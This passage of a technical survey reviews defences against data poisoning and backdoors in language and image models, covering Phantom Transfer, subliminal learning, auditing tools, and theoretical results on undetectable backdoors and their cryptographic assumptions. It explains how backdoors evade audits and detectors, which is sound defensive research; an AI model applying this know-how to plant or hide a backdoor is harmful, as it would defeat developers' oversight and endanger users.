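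A later paper, *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), reports that simple numerical representations of the text can reveal the topic of the hidden bias, even when the defender doesn't know which model wrote the data. A defender could use this to reject a whole dataset, but recognising a biased dataset is easier than picking out the examples that carry the bias.

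No published work appears to test a training-time representation defence, such as CBD or CAFT, on Phantom Transfer. The closest evidence comes from experiments that restrict how far fine-tuning can change a model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that such restrictions strengthened hidden influence, though they had expected the restrictions to weaken it.

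In their test with number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a model whose weights could all change freely named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. A model trained with rank-1 LoRA, which allows only a very simple change to each weight matrix, did so 87% of the time. In Phantom Transfer, the bias transferred more strongly with every LoRA setting than with unrestricted fine-tuning, and penalising large weight changes also strengthened it. Draganov and colleagues used LoRA for the open models in their main tests, so the attack might have looked weaker with unrestricted training.

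*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes liminal training, a modified fine-tuning procedure meant to defend against subliminal learning. It reduced the transfer of animal preferences through number sequences and written-out reasoning, although the effect varied by model and animal. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* that earlier defences, such as removing a steering vector (a direction in the model's activations that represents the trait), require the defender to know the trait in advance.

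STIFLE fine-tunes the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher. The trait should change the weights in nearly the same way each time, while the changes needed for each task differ. If Δ̄ is the average weight change and S measures how the changes vary between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is S⁻¹Δ̄, rescaled to length one. Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the components that vary most between datasets. The defender can then amplify this direction to see what the trait is, and remove the direction from the weights.

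STIFLE found and suppressed animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B with little effect on task performance. It needs several datasets that share a teacher, which a defender with one suspicious dataset may not have. Removing a steering vector may also fail against Phantom Transfer, because Draganov and colleagues largely failed to reproduce their attack by steering a teacher with such a vector as it wrote the data.

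### Audits after training, and use in practice

Audits can also miss poisoned models. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, direct questioning raised suspicion every time for the poisoned model without a trigger, compared with 30% of the time for a clean model, but it worked much less well for the poisoned model with a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished either poisoned model from a clean one.

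Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to test how well an auditor can recover a trigger. The auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't have the training data or a clean version of the model. Three gradient-based search methods never recovered the planted trigger, but they found strings that unlocked harmful answers in general.

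A simpler method, which tries about 24,000 candidate strings and ranks them by effect, found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. However, the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates. A real auditor could try every word in a model's vocabulary but not every phrase or writing style.

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) audits models in which a whole task, such as writing verse, triggers the attacker's content. It compares a fine-tuned model with its base model on 141 tasks, picks the three on which their predictions differ most, and looks for words that recur only in the fine-tuned model's answers. In tests on 216 poisoned models, it detected strong attacks more reliably than weak ones and raised few false alarms. Access to the models' hidden states did not help it find the poisoned task. The method would probably miss a change of attitude that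 the model expresses in different words each time.

There is little public evidence about whether developers use training-time representation defences in large-scale training, though they could be doing so without publishing it. Studies of these defences describe experiments, and the largest model in the CAFT tests, Qwen3-32B, was fine-tuned for a single epoch. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes how AI companies could filter data before training, or save all of it for later audits, but leaves which filtering and auditing techniques would work cheaply and reliably as a research question.

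## What theory says about telling a backdoor from an ordinary feature

Even if one defence fails against one attack, another defence might stop every attack. Several theoretical papers examine whether such a defence could exist. Their answers depend on what the attacker controls and what the defender is willing to assume.

### A trigger that nobody planted

Suppose a dataset contains 5,000 photographs of boats, and 250 of them come from a yacht dealer that puts a small white logo in the corner of every picture. No other class has the logo. A network trained on this data may well learn that the logo means "boat" and then classify a dog with the logo as a boat. Nobody attacked this dataset, but an attacker could have produced an identical one by adding the logo to the same 250 photographs, which would be a clean-label attack.

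The argument against a universal detector has four steps:

1. A detector works from the dataset, or from something computed from it, such as a model's losses or representations.
2. Some datasets could have arisen either with an attacker or without one.
3. The detector must give the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.
4. To do better than guess, it needs an assumption about natural data or about attacks.

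*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, by Khaddaj and colleagues, argues that a backdoor cannot be told from an ordinary feature without assumptions about the data. Classical methods for finding corrupted data assume, for example, that the clean data roughly follows a normal distribution, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues also pasted pictures of hats onto cat images in ImageNet without changing any labels, which made hats push the model's predictions for other images towards "cat". Some triggers arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet photograph can make a classifier answer "tennis ball", and antlers make a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to answer "deer".

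The second step is weaker for dirty-label attacks, because anyone can see that a 1 with a bright pixel is not a 5. That judgement still relies on outside knowledge of what digits look like, which is an assumption about the data, though a safe one.

The defender may also not need to know whether an attacker planted a pattern. A boat classifier should not rely on a dealer's logo, so suppressing the logo is right either way. Antlers are harder to judge, because they are a real sign of a deer but mislead the model when someone edits them into a picture of a horse. Whether a feature belongs to the task depends on what the developer wants, which the training data alone does not settle.

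### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Since a defender has to assume something, Khaddaj and colleagues propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They call any yes-or-no property of an input a feature φ. Let g_φ(k) be the average margin (how strongly the model prefers the given label) on examples with the feature when exactly k training examples have it. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

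$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

If p training examples contain the trigger, the assumption is that at k = αp the trigger is stronger than every other feature with p examples, by at least some δ > 0. Here α is the fraction of the data used to train each test model, usually one half.

The backdoor is assumed to be the strongest feature because a working backdoor must take the model from a low margin with no poisoned examples to a high one with all p, so the margin has to rise steeply somewhere in between. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. However, the steep rise need not happen at αp, the average number of poisoned examples in the random training subsets used to estimate strength. In one dirty-label test with 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, models trained on random halves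 of the data had already learned the backdoor fully, so extra poisoned images changed nothing. Estimated strength then separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of only 60.9%. Training on random 30% subsets raised the AUC to 99.3%, but a defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate wouldn't know which subset size to use.

The detector trains 100,000 models on random subsets and fits, for each example z, a list of weights w_z. The weight w_z[j] estimates how much including example j raises the margin on z. Poisoned examples should raise one another's margins, so the detector looks for the set V of p examples that maximises

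$$\sum_{z\in V}\Big(\underset{j\in V}{\mathrm{mean}}\;w_z[j]-\underset{j\notin V}{\mathrm{mean}}\;w_z[j]\Big).$$

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this set is exactly the poisoned one if the assumption holds with a large enough δ and the weights are accurate enough. The exact search is intractable and p is unknown, so they run a greedy search from many random starts and remove the 10% of examples that it selects most often.

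Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on triggered images rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An earlier method, which assumes that poisoned examples do not help a model classify clean ones, did slightly better in six of the eight but left accuracy on triggered images at 71% in one clean-label attack. On the boat dataset, the strongest-feature detector would probably flag the dealer's photographs, regardless of who added the logo. It would remove examples with some strong natural feature even from data without a trigger.

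### What an attacker who does the training can hide

An attacker who trains the model has more ways to hide a backdoor than one who only supplies data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a company that trains a classifier for a customer and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The paper calls the backdoor undetectable if no test that runs in reasonable (polynomial) time can tell the network from an honestly trained one.

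A company that trains a network for a customer can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in any classifier, if the customer can only query the network. The network treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. A small added circuit checks the signature and, if it is valid, overrides the network's answer. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original networks differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert.

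A stronger theorem covers a customer who sees all the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain simple networks. One type computes

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big),$$

where an honest trainer draws the vectors g_i at random from a normal distribution and trains only the w_i. The attacker draws the g_i from a distribution that looks normal but has a hidden pattern: for a secret vector k, every ⟨g_i, k⟩ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input shifts every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu), a term of 0.81 becomes −0.81, the whole sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

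Recognising the hidden pattern would require solving the Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE) problem, which is at least as hard as finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). A similar backdoor for ReLU networks relies on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to find a large group of nodes, all linked to each other, hidden in a random graph.

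An attacker who only poisons data cannot use either construction. The hidden pattern is in the g_i, which a defender who runs the training draws. A data poisoner can influence the weights only through examples, which stay in the dataset as evidence. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoning probably cannot meet their standard because spectral methods can find the poison, but this is unproven, and Qi and colleagues later built attacks that evade those methods. Fine-tuning is a partial exception, since the starting weights may come from a stranger and most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive further gradient descent.

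*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the theorem about visible weights covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, unlike those of a pretrained model. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that in the cosine network anyone can efficiently find manipulated inputs at least as strong as the attacker's, so the key gives no extra power.

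Their own construction works for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The trainer alters only how that matrix is drawn. When the compression is strong, inspecting the weights gives almost no help in detecting the change, even to a tester with unlimited computing power. The key lets the trainer change any input substantially while leaving the output nearly the same, which differs from forcing a chosen label. Only the proof that nobody else can make such changes relies on a hardness assumption.

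### Poisoned labels cannot carry a cryptographic secret

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a data poisoner cannot plant a trigger rule too complicated for any defender to learn, if the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. Suppose the attacker labels m examples as triggers or non-triggers, and the trained model then produces the attacker's output on new triggers and rarely on anything else. The training procedure has then learned the rule from m labelled examples, so a defender with m such examples could run the same procedure and obtain a copy of the rule.

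Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. When the trigger was any list with a number of at least 512 in one secret position, the attacker's model recognised new triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and a defender's model trained on the same number of labelled lists reached 85–93%. When the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both models stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's model had memorised much of its training data without learning the rule.

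The theorem assumes the defender has examples already marked as triggered or not, and obtaining those marks is the main difficulty for training-time defences. On the boat dataset, nobody could mark the examples with confidence. The theorem also assumes that the triggers in training follow the same distribution as those in the attack, so it does not cover attacks that use faint triggers in training and the full trigger later, or poisoned inputs that the attacker optimises against a secret.

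### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. They let the attacker alter the model directly. For a class F of yes-or-no functions, such as all networks of a given size, the game runs as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f in F.
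2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* in F that gives a different answer at x* but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must say which.

The positive results depend on the trigger being random. If the attacker could choose the trigger x*, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles and the defender could not tell them apart, just as nobody can tell the two boat datasets apart. Real attackers choose their triggers, which limits how far the positive results apply in practice.

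The outcome depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of F, a measure of complexity. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. With unlimited computing, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(F)\cdot\varepsilon)\big),$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. Defence therefore succeeds almost surely only when ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

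The defender trains many learners on separate small samples of the suspect function's answers, then takes a majority vote. Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and the backdoor alters the answers to a fraction ε = 0.00001 of inputs. For each sample, the defender labels about 20,000 random inputs with the suspect function. At least 80% of such samples contain no altered answer, and a good learner trained on one of these errs on a new input with probability at most 10/20,000, or 0.05%. The majority vote almost always gives the original answer, so the defender can detect a trigger when the suspect function disagrees with the vote. If the VC dimension were a million, the same error bound would be 50, which guarantees nothing. The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of parameters, so for a large language model the theorem guarantees protection only against extremely rare triggers.

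The exact defence takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn. They also prove that none exists for polynomial-size circuits, a very rich class, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Such obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from. The attacker takes a function whose answers look random, flips its answer at the trigger x*, and obfuscates the result. Without the function's secret key, a defender cannot tell the flipped answer from the original.

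Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and only about one random input in a million reaches any given endpoint 20 questions deep. A defender can flag inputs that reach very deep endpoints, without learning anything about the tree. Christiano and colleagues would like similar defences based on how a model computes its answer, and they suggest that access to the training process could help a defender even against an obfuscated model.

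### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor that cannot be detected may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 45 modulo 100, the user draws a random number, say 62, and asks the program for 37 + 62 = 99 and 45 − 62 = 83 (modulo 100), then for 99 + 83 = 82. Each question looks random, so an error planted at 37 + 45 no longer matters. The chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%, so repeating the procedure and taking the majority answer gives the right sum.

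Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar procedures work for models if the true labels in the world are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function dominated by a few simple patterns. The procedures produce essentially the same result whether or not the model has a backdoor. The defender needs only query access and no assumption about the model, but has to know that the task has such a structure. Nobody has shown that recognising photographs or answering questions does, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence for real systems.

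### The hardness assumptions after autumn 2026

The strongest-feature guarantee, Kaneko's theorem, the VC-dimension result and the proofs about removal do not rely on cryptography. The table lists the results that do.

| Result | Assumption | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor in any classifier | One-way functions exist | The attacker has no secure signature to hide |
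| Backdoor in cosine networks | CLWE is hard | A test of the weights could reveal it |
| Backdoor in single-layer ReLU networks | Planted clique is hard | A test of the weights could reveal it |
| Backdoor in deep networks with a random first layer | Learning With Errors (LWE) is hard | Others could find the same manipulations, but the backdoor stays hidden |
| No efficient defence for circuits | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | The theorem no longer rules out a defence |

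LWE is the problem of finding a secret vector s from many random vectors a and the values ⟨a, s⟩, each with a small error added, modulo a whole number. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that solving LWE on average would also solve lattice problems that researchers believe are hard in the worst case.

In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* identifies them as variants of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, which use lattices with extra algebraic structure. The algorithm doesn't break the cosine-network backdoor, which relies on arbitrary lattices, or the deep-network result, which relies on ordinary LWE. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic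 said its other papers had raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) gives an algorithm for a close relative of LWE, but it needs more samples than the known conversion from LWE can supply.

On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and said that these do not affect the new post-quantum standards. A flaw in one signature scheme would not stop the attacker from using another. The companies have withheld the details, so outsiders cannot check whether the weaknesses affect the assumptions behind known obfuscation methods. The announcements do not mention planted clique.

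### What each family of defences assumes

| Defences | Assumption | A case that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE | Poisoned and clean examples are separable in a model's representations | Some triggered images keep their correct labels, so the model mixes the groups |
| ABL, HARVEY, CBD, honeypots, DPoE, TR | The backdoor is learned faster, or by a simpler model, than the real task | A pretrained model learns its task before the backdoor |
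| DBD | A poisoned image's label conflicts with its content | A clean-label attack |
| The detector of Khaddaj and colleagues | The trigger is the strongest feature | A natural feature, such as antlers, is stronger |
| CAFT, MB-Defense, Locphylax, dummy backdoors | Different backdoors share internal structure | The attacker's backdoor works through features or components that the defender's backdoors do not use |

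Violating some of these assumptions weakens an attack more than violating others. A weak or slowly learned trigger usually makes a worse attack, so the "strongest" and "learned faster" assumptions are tied to the attack's success. An attack can succeed without separability, as Qi and colleagues showed with their patch attack. Shared structure is a regularity observed among the backdoors that researchers have planted, and no theorem proves that an attacker must follow it.
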